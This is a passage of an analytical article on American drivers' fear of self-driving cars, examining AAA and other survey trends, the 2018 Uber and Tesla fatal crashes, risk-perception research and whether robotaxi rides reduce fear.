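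One question was about drivers' comfort with Level 5 automation, which can drive anywhere at any time, in different kinds of transport. The share who were at least somewhat comfortable with it fell over the period for privately owned cars, rental cars, buses and ride-hailing vehicles, and rose only for trains and subways. All of these trends were statistically significant. The growing comfort with automated trains and subways suggests that drivers had not turned against automation in general.

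The ride-hailing question asked about a "ride-hailing vehicle (Uber, Lyft, etc.)/taxi" with Level 5 technology, though the Foundation describes the result as a fall in comfort with robotaxis. Real robotaxis are Level 4, so the answers may understate how many drivers would accept one.

The Foundation found a similar pattern when it asked how much drivers would trust each level of automation to help avoid a crash. Between 2019 and 2025, trust rose in Level 2, where the driver must still watch the road, and fell in Levels 4 and 5. The decline was significant among men, and drivers with a university degree showed a similar decline. Both groups were also more inclined to want high levels of automation in their own cars, so trust was falling among some of the technology's most likely customers.

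The Foundation asked drivers which level they would choose if cost were no barrier. Between 20% and 26% chose Level 2, depending on the year, and that share grew over time. No other level had a significant trend. In 2021, the Foundation added a question about which level would feel safest in a car drivers used regularly. The share choosing Level 2 also rose on that question, while the share choosing Level 4 fell and Level 5 was the least popular answer.

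These results are the best evidence of how opinion shifted after AAA changed its method. They suggest that drivers who knew something about automation became less comfortable with fully self-driving cars between 2019 and 2025. They don't show how drivers felt in April 2018, because the series begins more than a year later.

### The drivers who answered twice

A trend across yearly samples doesn't show whether individuals changed their minds. The Foundation examined this in 316 drivers who chose a preferred level in 2019 or 2020 and again in 2024 or 2025. It reported the share of each starting group that moved up, moved down or stayed put, and the number of drivers at each level can be calculated from those percentages.

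| Preferred level | Drivers in 2019 or 2020 | Drivers in 2024 or 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 33 | 38 |
| 1 | 30 | 33 |
| 2 | 76 | 100 |
| 3 | 70 | 65 |
| 4 | 58 | 39 |
| 5 | 49 | 41 |

The Foundation emphasised movement towards the middle. About half of those who started at Level 0 or 1 moved up, and 57% of those who started at Level 4 or 5 moved down. Some of this would happen even if overall opinion had stayed the same. People at Level 0 can't move down and people at Level 5 can't move up, so if people answer a little inconsistently from one survey to the next, those at the ends will tend to move towards the middle.

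The totals are more informative because inconsistent answers in both directions tend to cancel out. Level 2 gained 24 drivers, while Level 3, which the Foundation included in the general shift towards "moderate" automation, lost five. Levels 4 and 5 together fell from 107 drivers to 80, because 54 people left them and 27 joined. If moves in the two directions had been equally likely, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than once in 200 tries. These 316 people, as a group, did shift away from fully self-driving cars, and most of those who left Levels 4 and 5 chose a level at which the car still needs a person.

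The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety cautioned that these 316 drivers don't necessarily represent the country and that it hadn't designed the survey to follow individuals. It acknowledged that its questions are general and that its definitions of the levels, now nearly ten years old, may not match how drivers think about the technology in their own cars. The Foundation is preparing new national surveys on particular driver assistance features and the robotaxis now in service.

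## The 2018 crashes and what people say they fear

Two people died in widely reported crashes after AAA's late 2017 survey and before the one that produced the 73%. A self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, and a driver died in a car with driver assistance, which AAA's question didn't cover. AAA linked the rise in fear to "high profile incidents" involving self-driving technology.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

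A self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, in Tempe, Arizona, at 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide, lit road, away from any pedestrian crossing. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and software, and it had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

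In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the system did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
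| 5.2 | 44.6 | Lidar, which measures distance with lasers, detected her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 44.8 | The classification switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | The software classified her as a bicycle, then predicted that she would travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | It classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her |
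| 1.2 | 43.2 | It classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, registered an emergency and held off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | It sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator took the steering wheel |

The system detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash, but it couldn't work out where she was going. The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object, as it repeatedly did with Herzberg. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's design didn't account for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

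Uber had also limited how the car could brake. Its engineers worried about false alarms, so they programmed a one-second pause for the software to check the hazard or the operator to take over. The car covered about 60 feet during the pause and gave the operator no warning. After the pause, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not to make the impact less severe. The small drop in speed before the crash was for a right turn at the next junction.

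The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off while driving the car. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. The emergency braking prevented a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, so they probably overstate somewhat how well the braking would have worked.

The operator's phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. The operator looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, and did so 23 times in the last three minutes. The final glance began about six seconds before the impact and lasted five. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her more slowly, and it named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber,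 which had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one and rarely checked what the remaining operator was doing. Other factors were Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

The NTSB adopted this account in November 2019, so the people AAA called in April 2018 could have known very little of it. Most of those who had heard about the crash would have known only that a self-driving car had killed a woman crossing the road.

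### The Tesla crash in Mountain View

Five days after Herzberg's death, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot left its lane on a California highway and hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. Its driver, Walter Huang, died in hospital. In *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*, the NTSB found that Autopilot had steered the car into the space between the highway and an exit because of the system's limits, and that the driver had failed to react. He was probably distracted by a game on his phone and relied too heavily on Autopilot.

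Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, so Huang still had to watch the road. In *Fatal Tesla crash highlights risk of partial automation* (2018), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, treated the crash as a lesson in "the perils of trusting" such systems to do all the driving.

The two crashes must have looked similar to anyone following the news. Huang had used Autopilot continuously for 18 minutes and 55 seconds, almost exactly as long as the Uber car had been driving itself. Amitai Bin-Nun, who worked for a group that supports self-driving vehicles, warned in Morning Consult's *Americans Less Trusting of Self-Driving Safety Following High-Profile Accidents* (2018) that people often "just lumped together" all such cars.

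It is somewhat reasonable to judge self-driving cars by both crashes. In each case, a person stopped paying attention because the machine usually drove well enough. But a fully self-driving car, the kind AAA asked about, doesn't depend on anyone's attention, so it wouldn't have this danger. Uber's software failed to recognise a woman with a bicycle, which is a much better reason to worry about riding in one.

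The Uber crash was also better known. Morning Consult found that 60% of adults had seen, read or heard at least something about it, compared with 40% for the Tesla crash. It might also affect opinion more, according to a March 2018 comment from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2018), because few people use Autopilot but "almost everyone is a pedestrian".

### Did the crashes cause the rise?

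AAA's explanation is plausible. AAA telephoned people about three weeks after the Tempe crash and two weeks after the Mountain View crash. The ten-point rise was too large to be sampling error, and it followed a year in which fear had fallen by 15 points. Something seems to have reversed the trend, and a death reported on the national news is the obvious candidate.

Minor collisions in which another driver is to blame don't appear to frighten many people, who may not hear about them. In autumn 2017 General Motors told California regulators that its self-driving cars had been in six crashes in September, none of them the cars' fault. AAA's survey that December found less fear than any of its other telephone surveys. Greg Brannon of AAA therefore made too strong a claim when he said in Insurance Journal that "any incident involving an autonomous vehicle is likely to shake consumer trust".

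The main weakness in AAA's case is the lack of a comparison group. To measure the effect of the crashes, a researcher would want to know how fear changed between December and April among similar drivers who hadn't heard about them. AAA didn't report separate results for drivers who had heard about the crashes and those who hadn't. Even that comparison would have been imperfect, because people who follow news about cars differ from people who don't.

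Fear was also higher in January 2017, at 78%, than after the crashes. In May 2017, 54% of US adults were at least somewhat worried about driverless vehicles and 56% would not have wanted to ride in one, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans had concerns about self-driving cars before fatal Arizona accident*. Even if the crashes caused the entire rise from 63% in December to 73% in April, the December share was already about six-sevenths of the April share.

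The December figure may have been a temporary dip that would have ended anyway. In January 2019, ten months after the Tempe crash, 71% of drivers were still afraid. AASHTO Journal's *AAA Survey* reported that AAA again attributed this to high-profile crashes, but AAA's figures fit a lasting shock from the crashes and a return to the usual level of fear about equally well.

### Other measurements of the same weeks

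A second poll makes it much harder to dismiss the crashes as a cause. Morning Consult surveyed about 2,200 adults in mid-January 2018 and another 2,200 from 29 March to 1 April. The share who thought self-driving cars were less safe than human drivers rose from 36% to 50%, and the share who thought they were safer fell from 33% to 27%. The margin of error on the change is about 3 points, far less than the 14-point rise. Morning Consult asked a different question and surveyed different people, so an unusually relaxed sample in AAA's December survey can't explain this rise.

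In Morning Consult's figures, the share of people answering "less safe" rose 14 points, but the share answering "safer" fell only six. The other eight points seem to have come from people who had chosen neither answer in January, such as those who were undecided or saw little difference in safety. The crashes may have given people with no firm opinion a reason to form a negative one.

*Automated Vehicle Failure* (Tapiro, Wyman and colleagues, 2022) reports an online survey of US adults about self-driving vehicles that began roughly two weeks before Herzberg died and ran until 30 April, collecting 1,409 responses. General impression, trust, acceptance and perceived safety all dropped significantly after the crash. The first three were back at their earlier levels about a month later, but perceived safety had not recovered when the survey closed.

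This study is the best evidence on timing because it used the same questionnaire before and after the crash, with a gap of weeks instead of months. But different people answered in early March and in April, and some of the April group may have taken part because the crash had interested them in the subject. The study also had no comparison group of people who hadn't heard the news.

If the pattern applied to drivers in general, AAA phoned them when opinion was near its lowest. Trust and acceptance might already have recovered by the time it published the 73% figure on 22 May. Fear of riding might also have eased if it behaves more like trust than like perceived safety, but nobody seems to have tested that.

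The reaction on Twitter was larger but is harder to interpret. Penmetsa, Sheinidashtegol and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of the autonomous vehicle crashes on public perception of the technology*, used software to score the sentiment of more than 1.7 million tweets from the 15 days before and after the crashes. The negative share rose from 14% to 46% among tweets about "self-driving" or "autonomous" technology, and from 19% to 30% among tweets about Uber. A tweet reporting that a car has killed someone is likely to score as negative whatever its author thinks of the technology, so the increases probably reflect what people were tweeting about more than how many had changed their minds.

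In 2019 a cycling organisation in Pittsburgh, where companies had been testing self-driving cars since 2016, asked cyclists and pedestrians how Herzberg's death had changed their opinion about sharing the road with these cars. Ogungbire and Pulugurtha (2023), in *Does non-motorists’ safety perception of autonomous vehicles vary across opinion change*, analysed the 726 complete answers. About 36% of respondents had a more negative opinion, 61% reported no change and 3% had a more positive one.

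The sample doesn't represent Pittsburgh or the country, since about half of the respondents were members of the organisation. The question also prompted people to report a change, and someone who had always disliked the cars could easily cite the crash as a reason. Surprisingly, even the 263 people whose opinion had worsened after the crash felt safer, as a group, around self-driving cars than around ordinary ones. Among them, 36% rated sharing the road with self-driving cars as safe (4 or 5 on a five-point scale), while only 17% gave ordinary cars that rating.

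Deaths inside a car with driver assistance may affect public opinion less than the death of a pedestrian. The consultancy AlixPartners surveyed car owners a few weeks before news broke in 2016 that a driver had died in a Tesla on Autopilot, and repeated the survey in mid-July. Fortune (2016) reported that interest in self-driving cars had fallen by about three points, while awareness of them had risen by about ten. If both surveys had about 1,500 respondents, as the second did, a three-point fall is within the margin of error. The effect on Tesla's name recognition was clearer. According to CIO's *U.S. driver interest in self-driving cars dips slightly after Tesla crash*, the share naming Tesla when asked which self-driving cars they knew of rose from 23% to 55%, although Tesla didn't sell one.

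All these surveys lack a comparison group, which an experiment can supply by giving different crash news to randomly chosen people. *A General Framework to Forecast the Adoption of Novel Products* (2021) comes close. In one experiment, participants read crash and death rates for conventional and self-driving cars, along with the share of self-driving crashes in which it would be unclear who was responsible. In another, they read about savings in travel time and emissions instead of the crash rates. Both versions combined a benefit with a worrying fact and presented crashes as statistics, whereas the news from Tempe was about one woman's death.

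Together, these studies make it very likely that the crashes increased fear in the spring of 2018. They don't show that the crashes caused the whole ten-point rise in AAA's survey, or that the effect lasted long.

### The jump of January 2023

Fear rose even more between AAA's surveys of January 2022 and January 2023, from 55% to 68%. If nothing comparable to the Tempe crash triggered this larger rise, the timing of the 2018 rise is weaker evidence that the crash caused it.

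In its report on the survey, WTOP (2023), a Washington radio station, mentioned Tesla's recall of nearly 363,000 cars with its "Full Self-Driving" software. The recall came too late to be the trigger, because it was in February and AAA had finished its interviews on 17 January. Ionescu (2023), in *Majority of American Drivers 'Afraid' of 'Self-Driving' Cars*, pointed to a series of crashes and federal investigations. These could have gradually worn down people's confidence, but they weren't a single event with a date, and almost any year has a series of crashes.

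Brannon's explanation, that crashes caused by over-reliance on driver assistance frightened people, doesn't fit the Foundation's yearly survey very well. If it were right, concern about driver assistance should have grown, but every concern the Foundation measured about Level 2 driver assistance declined from 2019 to 2025. Concern could still have risen in one year during that period, and part of AAA's jump may come from a change in whose answers it counted.

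In October 2023 another car knocked a pedestrian in San Francisco into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and dragged her about 20 feet, and California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. In AAA's next survey, in January 2024, 66% of drivers were afraid, down two points from the previous survey. Perhaps the crash did raise fear but the effect wore off within three months, as trust and acceptance recovered within a month in 2018. Either way, AAA's yearly figures don't reliably rise after a notorious crash, and they can rise a lot without one.

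### What people say they fear

AAA's 2018 question didn't cover why people were afraid. In January 2020, AAA asked what would make people feel safer in a self-driving car, and loss of control stood out as a concern. AAA found that 72% would feel safer if they could take over when something went wrong, and 69% would feel safer with a human backup driver. Only 47% would feel safer knowing the car had passed rigorous tests and inspections, and 42% after seeing or experiencing a demonstration.

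More people wanted a person who could intervene than wanted proof that the car worked. The Uber car in Tempe had a human backup driver and a working steering wheel, but it still struck and killed Herzberg. The NTSB described long periods of distraction as a typical result of "automation complacency", the tendency to stop monitoring a system that rarely fails. A takeover option would comfort most passengers, but it would protect them only if they were watching the road, and having to do that defeats much of the purpose of a self-driving car.

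In a 2016 survey by Schoettle and Sivak, two years before the crashes, 94.5% of 618 Americans wanted a steering wheel and pedals, or some other controls, even in a completely self-driving car. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, an article on forensic software, cites the result as an example of people's reluctance to hand decisions to a machine.

The AAA Foundation's yearly survey is the best source on specific worries because it has separate questions about each level of automation. The table shows the share of drivers in 2025 who were "very" or "extremely" concerned about Level 2 driver assistance and Level 5 full self-driving.

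| Concern | Level 2 | Level 5 | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malfunction | 47.2% | 80.6% | 33.4 points |
| Hacking | 36.0% | 68.1% | 32.1 points |
| Price | 46.8% | 71.7% | 24.9 points |
| Data privacy | 39.6% | 61.4% | 21.8 points |

Malfunction is the leading concern at both levels, and concern about it increases most when there is no human driver. This makes sense because the driver of a Level 2 car can steer if lane keeping fails, but a passenger in a Level 5 car may have no way to respond. Concern about hacking increases almost as much, probably for the same reason.

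These percentages measure concern about self-driving cars, which isn't the same as fear of riding in one. Price ranks above hacking at Level 5, for example, but a car's purchase price is not a reason to be afraid of riding in it. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety also gave respondents a list of concerns, and people can easily say they are very concerned about a malfunction when a survey suggests one. The comparison between levels is more informative than the percentages themselves because the wording was the same for both.

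The Foundation suggested that media coverage had contributed to these worries. Its examples were stories about robotaxis that drove past stopped school buses, went through active police scenes or made illegal U-turns. This is plausible, but the survey didn't ask people what they had read or seen.

People who distrust the technology differ from those who trust it in what worries them most. *Users’ Trust in and Concerns about Automated Driving Systems* (2021) separated the two groups in the Foundation's survey from autumn 2019. Among those who distrusted automation, the three main concerns about Level 5 were having no control over the driving, malfunction and having no option to drive manually. Among those who trusted it, the main concern was price, followed by malfunction. Loss of control may not be why the first group distrusted automation, because they were more worried than the second about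 every item on the list.

Liability is also a common concern, though less clearly a fear, because someone might want to know who would pay after a crash without being afraid of having one. In AAA's 2020 survey, 57% of Americans wanted more information about who would be legally responsible for crashes with self-driving cars, compared with 51% for safety laws, 49% for hacking and 44% for how the cars would work.

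### Vividness, dread and blame

One explanation psychologists have offered for fears like these is that people judge how common a danger is by how easily they can think of examples. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked people to estimate how many Americans died each year from each of 41 causes, telling some of them for scale that motor accidents killed about 50,000. People tended to overestimate dramatic causes such as homicide and tornadoes, and to underestimate less dramatic ones such as diabetes and asthma. They also thought homicide was more common than suicide, when the reverse was true.

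In April 2018, a driver judging the safety of self-driving cars could remember one death and probably no uneventful journeys. Small details can make a crash more memorable. After the fatal Tesla crash of 2016, a witness said that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) lists three British newspaper articles in its references that put this claim in their headlines. If the driver was watching the film, that is evidence about his attention, but not about how often such cars crash.

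Fear caused by vivid memories should fade as news coverage does, and trust and acceptance did recover within about a month in the study by Tapiro and colleagues. But most drivers in AAA's surveys were already afraid in 2016 and 2017, long before Herzberg's death, so something more lasting must also contribute.

Dread is a plausible explanation for this fear. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic described studies in which people rated 81 hazards, from bicycles to nuclear reactors, on characteristics such as whether the risk was voluntary, controllable, new or well understood. Two dimensions accounted for most of the variation in the ratings. "Dread" combined a lack of control with fatal or catastrophic consequences, and "unknown" covered hazards that were new or hard to observe. The more dread a hazard inspired, the riskier people thought it was and the more they wanted the government to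 regulate it. Experts' ratings of risk followed the expected number of deaths much more closely.

Self-driving cars weren't among the hazards, but passengers would probably see them as newer than ordinary cars, harder to see into and out of their control. The lack of control would explain why a steering wheel reassures more people than a safety test does. Drivers' belief that they are better than average probably makes them even less willing to give up control. Slovic also argued that a small accident in an unfamiliar system can cause more alarm than a train crash that kills many, because people take it as a sign of worse to come. The Tempe crash, the first known case of a self-driving car killing a pedestrian, fits that description well.

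A third explanation is that people judge machines more harshly than humans for the same mistake. Liu, Du and Xu tested this in *Machines versus humans* (2019) by giving people short descriptions of crashes and varying whether a human or a self-driving system was driving. Participants tended to rate the crash as more severe when the car was self-driving, even when another road user had caused it. The researchers attributed this to people's existing negative feelings about such cars.

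People can judge a crash more harshly without blaming the machine more. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues described cases in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one had made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both had, participants blamed the machine less.

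In Tempe, the software failed to recognise Herzberg and the operator wasn't looking, so the experiment suggests that people who knew the details would have blamed the operator more than the car. They could still have been afraid to ride in a car whose software couldn't tell what she was.

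## Whether riding in one reduces the fear

AAA and the robotaxi industry expect people to become less afraid once they have taken a ride. In AAA's 2025 announcement for Idaho, its spokesman Matthew Conde said that with personal experience "some of the fears may quickly subside". Conde found his own self-driving ride in Arizona exciting at first, but by the end he felt much like any other passenger. J.D. Power (2024) called experience "a main driver of trust and acceptance". Waymo has invited Phoenix residents into its cars since 2017, saying it wanted them to learn about the technology first-hand.

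Riders are much more comfortable with self-driving cars than other people are. It is harder to show that riding made them so.

### How many people have ridden

Few Americans have ridden in a self-driving car, with survey estimates ranging from 4% to 10%. Pew's February 2026 survey found 5% of adults had. Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car* reported about 7%, using the Transportation Heartbeat of America, a university survey of travel habits that questioned 8,567 adults in February and March 2026. James's *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest* reported 10% from a Gallup poll conducted several months earlier. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) reported 4%.

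| Survey | Date | What it asked | Had ridden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gallup | October 2025 | Whether people had ever ridden in a driverless car | 10% |
| Pew | February 2026 | "Do you ever ride in a driverless car", defined as one without a driver | 5% |
| Transportation Heartbeat | February to March 2026 | "Have you ridden in an autonomous vehicle?" | 7% |
| YouGov | May 2026 | Whether people would want to ride, with "I already have" among the answers | 4% |

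The gap between the Pew and Heartbeat survey results is unlikely to be due to chance, because both samples are large enough that the margin of error on each figure should be less than one percentage point.

The wording probably matters more. Pew Research Center (2026) asked in the present tense, so someone who took one robotaxi ride on holiday two years ago could honestly answer no. That ride would count under the Heartbeat question, which Batur and Pendyala give in full. That question also uses the term "autonomous vehicle", which some people apply to a Tesla on Autopilot.

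The surveys may also have sampled different kinds of people. Pew uses a probability-based panel. The Heartbeat's first wave, in late 2024, took volunteers from a commercial opinion panel until it had filled quotas for characteristics such as age, income and region (Robbennolt, Beliveau and colleagues, 2025, *Transportation Heartbeat of America Survey Wave 1*). If the 2026 wave did the same, careless answers could explain some of the difference, since two people in every hundred wrongly ticking "yes" would add two points. However, the first wave included attention checks and excluded anyone who finished in under ten minutes. YouGov's panel also consists of volunteers, yet it produced the lowest figure of the four.

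The number of rides given provides a rough check on these figures. According to Fortune, Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, or about 26 million a year. There are roughly 270 million adults in the United States, so Gallup's 10% would be 27 million people and the Heartbeat's 7% about 19 million. Waymo carried fewer passengers in earlier years, and many of its rides go to repeat customers. Shared rides and other companies' vehicles add to the total, but probably not enough to produce 27 million different riders by October 2025. Even Pew's 5%, about 13 million people, looks a little high. Some people who told pollsters they had ridden in a self-driving car had probably been in a car with only driver assistance.

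### Riders, onlookers and everyone else

Pew also asked how comfortable people would be riding in a driverless car. Among those who had ridden in one, 40% said they would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of those who hadn't. Among all adults, 71% said they would be "not too" or "not at all" comfortable.

Riders are much more likely than non-riders to be very comfortable (40% versus 5%), but about seven in ten very comfortable Americans have never ridden in a self-driving car. Riders are only 5% of adults, so they contribute about two percentage points to the national total (5% × 40%), while non-riders contribute nearly five (93% × 5%). Even after riding, 60% of riders did not describe themselves as very comfortable.

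The Heartbeat survey, which set a lower bar for comfort, found a similar gap. Nearly 72% of riders would be at least somewhat comfortable riding alone in a self-driving car, compared with 21% of other people. Riders were also about three times as likely to trust AI-powered transport. However, about three-quarters of Americans wanted to be able to take over manually if something went wrong, and Batur and Pendyala found that riders wanted this as much as non-riders did. Even if a ride does calm people, it doesn't seem to remove the worry about control that AAA found in its 2020 survey.

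People who live near robotaxis but have never used one are less confident in them than riders are, but more confident than non-riders nationwide. J.D. Power found in 2024 that 76% of robotaxi riders were confident about riding in a fully self-driving vehicle, compared with 34% of non-riders in cities with robotaxis and 20% of people across the country who had never ridden. In a survey reported by InsideEVs, about 30% of parents in Waymo's service areas would let their children ride in a robotaxi, compared with 12% of parents in cities without Waymo.

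These comparisons don't establish that seeing the cars reassures people. Companies have launched in places such as San Francisco and Austin, where residents were probably keener on new technology than most Americans before the cars arrived. In a 2026 San Francisco Chronicle poll of 1,077 of the city's registered voters, 42% considered self-driving cars "a good thing", 18% reacted negatively and 39% had mixed feelings, Mass Transit reported. Without a similar poll from before the cars arrived, there is no way to tell how much of this support is new.

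The evidence from Los Angeles is less encouraging. The USC Schaeffer Center's *Rise of the Machines* describes a survey of 1,280 county residents conducted between February and May 2026. Only 5% had used a driverless ride service in the past year, while about 28% had used one with a driver, such as Uber or Lyft. Many of the rest must have seen the cars often. Kyla Thomas, the sociologist who directs the survey, told LAist that Waymos were "everywhere" in Thomas's neighbourhood. Yet just 9% of residents rated self-driving vehicles safe or very safe from accidents, the lowest share for any form of transport in the survey.

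Angelenos rated everything poorly, so the 9% is less damning than it looks. Only 27% rated private cars safe from accidents, and the 12% for Uber and Lyft is not significantly different from the 9% for driverless cars. Still, few people in Los Angeles think robotaxis are safe, even after more than a year of service open to the public.

### Who chooses to ride

People who already feel comfortable with self-driving cars are more likely to ride in one. Researchers call this selection, and it can produce a large gap in fear between riders and non-riders even if riding has no effect on anyone's fear.

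The Heartbeat figures could arise even if riding changed nobody's mind. Suppose that 247 of 1,000 adults are comfortable with riding alone, which matches the survey's national share of 24.7%. Then 50 of those 247 take a ride, along with 20 of the other 753, and none of them change their minds. Of the 70 riders, 50 are comfortable, or 71%. Of the 930 people who didn't ride, 197 are comfortable, or 21%. Both percentages are almost exactly the same as the survey's.

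For selection to explain the whole gap, comfortable people would have to be about eight times as likely as others to take a ride. That is a large difference, but believable for something optional, new and available in few places. Men and younger adults were more comfortable with the cars and also more likely to have ridden in one, which also suggests selection. In the Heartbeat survey, 10.2% of men had ridden, compared with 4.1% of women, and 12.8% of people aged 25 to 44 had, compared with 1.1% of those aged 65 or over. Geography and money explain part of this pattern, however, since riding rates were also higher in the West and among richer households.

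J.D. Power's own research contains a good deal of evidence that people who already trust self-driving cars are more likely to ride in them. In announcing its first study of robotaxi riders, in 2023, the company called them "new-tech adopters". AutoInformed reported that 47% of these riders gained trust during a ride, 2% lost it and 51% kept what the company called their "already high level of trust". So about half had little fear to begin with. The 47% figure better supports the industry's claim, but it depends on riders correctly remembering how they felt before they got in.

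Riding in self-driving cars has had little effect on national opinion so far, whichever explanation is right. Even if riding caused the entire difference between 21% and 72%, it would have raised the share of Americans who are comfortable by just 3.6 percentage points, because only 7% of adults have ridden in one.

### Before and after a ride

Asking the same people before and after a ride avoids comparing keen riders with reluctant non-riders. Wang, Hu and colleagues did this with truly driverless taxis on public roads in Guangzhou, China, in late 2023, and reported the results in *An Exploration of Users’ Trust in and Willingness to Pay* (2024). They took each of 30 people who had never been in a self-driving vehicle on a 15-kilometre trip of about 40 minutes in a taxi run by Pony.ai.

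Average trust rose by 0.74 points on a scale from 1 to 7, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.34 to 1.13. This is a moderate change, about an eighth of the scale's range. Willingness to use and pay for such taxis rose among the men, but the study included only ten women and detected no rise among them.

There are several reasons not to apply this result to American drivers. The participants were between 18 and 36 years old, two experimenters rode with them, and every ride went smoothly. The questions also changed, from whether participants "would feel safe" in the vehicle before the ride to whether they "felt safe" afterwards. Someone could have felt safe on that ride and still be nervous about the next one.

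A much larger group had a rougher ride in Dunedin, Florida. For *Impacts of Riding Comfort on the Attitudes of Riders, Drivers, and Pedestrians* (2023), Long, Shi and colleagues surveyed 161 people who rode a ten-passenger automated shuttle between May and July 2022. The shuttle had no steering wheel or pedals, but an attendant was on board. It followed a fixed loop of about a mile at no more than 20 kilometres an hour. Passengers rated their comfort on a five-point scale before the ride or in its first few minutes, and again after at least ten minutes. A research assistant counted the abrupt stops.

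The shuttle often braked abruptly, for overtaking cars, for branches hanging into the road and when it lost its communications link. These stops made passengers much more likely to feel less comfortable after the ride than before it. For a passenger with an income of $100,000 or less and a commute of half an hour or less, the coefficients in the researchers' model imply that the chance of this was about 5% with no abrupt stops, about 29% with one and about 75% with two. With no abrupt stops, the same passenger had about a 27% chance of feeling more comfortable. During the survey, another vehicle also ran into the back of the shuttle just after it had braked. Nobody was hurt, but all four participants on board became more negative about riding in it.

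The Dunedin study suggests that riding in a self-driving vehicle doesn't by itself reduce fear, although a slow shuttle in 2022 is a poor guide to a Waymo in 2026, and discomfort isn't quite fear. A ride shows people how the vehicle behaves, and a vehicle that behaves badly will put them off. Studies that include only good rides can't detect this. *The effect of ride experience on changing opinions toward autonomous vehicle safety*, for example, looked at how opinions changed after "a successful AV ride".

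Long and colleagues list ten earlier studies of people who rode in real self-driving cars or shuttles, with 17 to 532 participants each. In some, a fair number of riders came away more negative. Liu and Xu found that riding made ambivalent people more positive, which may be because people with mixed feelings need a smaller change in attitude than people who are terrified.

Longer use might have a different effect from a single demonstration. Between September 2019 and March 2020, researchers from Arizona State University worked with Waymo and the Phoenix area's transit authority on a pilot in which people could call a self-driving car for ordinary trips, such as commuting, shopping and eating out (ASU News, *ASU transportation study supports expanded autonomous vehicle use*, 2021). Participants mostly felt positive about the cars, and rated them above their usual subsidised rides for comfort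 and waiting time. These results reflect well on the service, but they don't measure whether riding in the cars made participants less afraid.

The before-and-after studies in Guangzhou and Dunedin share two weaknesses. They had no comparison group, so they can't separate the effect of the ride from other influences, such as participants' wish to please the researcher who arranged it. Everyone in them had also agreed to ride, so the data exclude drivers who would refuse, the kind of people AAA's "afraid" figure is meant to count.

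Researchers could fix the first weakness by offering free rides to a randomly chosen half of a sample and then surveying both halves. They would have to compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't, because comparing only those who accepted would reintroduce selection bias. If rides reduced the share who are afraid from 70% to 60%, and everyone accepted, researchers would need about 350 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change. If only half accepted, the difference between the groups would shrink to five points, and they would need about 1,400 people in each. A company giving half a million rides a week could afford that. Researchers still wouldn't learn how the people who turned down a free ride would have felt after one.

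On current evidence, a smooth first ride probably makes people who are willing to ride somewhat more trusting. It is unknown whether it would do the same for the frightened majority.

### Half a million rides a week

Most Americans tell pollsters that they don't want to ride in a robotaxi. In AAA's January 2025 survey, 53% said they would not choose to. Marist Poll's *Self-Driving Taxis, October 2025* (2025) reports that 56% of adults were unlikely to try one, and in YouGov's May 2026 survey 55% probably or definitely would not want to ride in a driverless car. Yet Waymo "has not had any trouble finding customers", according to CoMotion's *Robotaxis’ public opinion problem*.

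Both can be true because Waymo's service is tiny compared with the country. The table shows how many customers would account for 26 million rides a year, depending on how often each one rides. The last column assumes that a tenth of the country's roughly 240 million licensed drivers, or 24 million, live where Waymo operates.

| Each customer rides | Customers needed | Share of all US drivers | Share of drivers in served areas |
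| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Once a week | 500,000 | 0.2% | 2% |
| Once a month | 2.2 million | 0.9% | 9% |
| Once every three months | 6.5 million | 2.7% | 27% |

In January 2025, 13% of drivers told AAA that they would trust a self-driving vehicle. If the same share applies in the areas Waymo serves, that is about 3.1 million people. They could fill every Waymo by riding about once every six weeks, even if every other driver in those areas were afraid to ride. In practice, Waymo needs fewer of them, because tourists and people without a driving licence also ride.

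In the Heartbeat survey, more than a quarter of people who had ridden in a self-driving car were not comfortable riding alone in one. But people compare a self-driving car with their other options, and they worry about more than crashes. In USC's survey, 21% of women in Los Angeles County rated driverless vehicles safe from harassment or crime, compared with 13% for services like Uber and Lyft. A woman going home late at night might be more uneasy about a stranger driving her than about the software.

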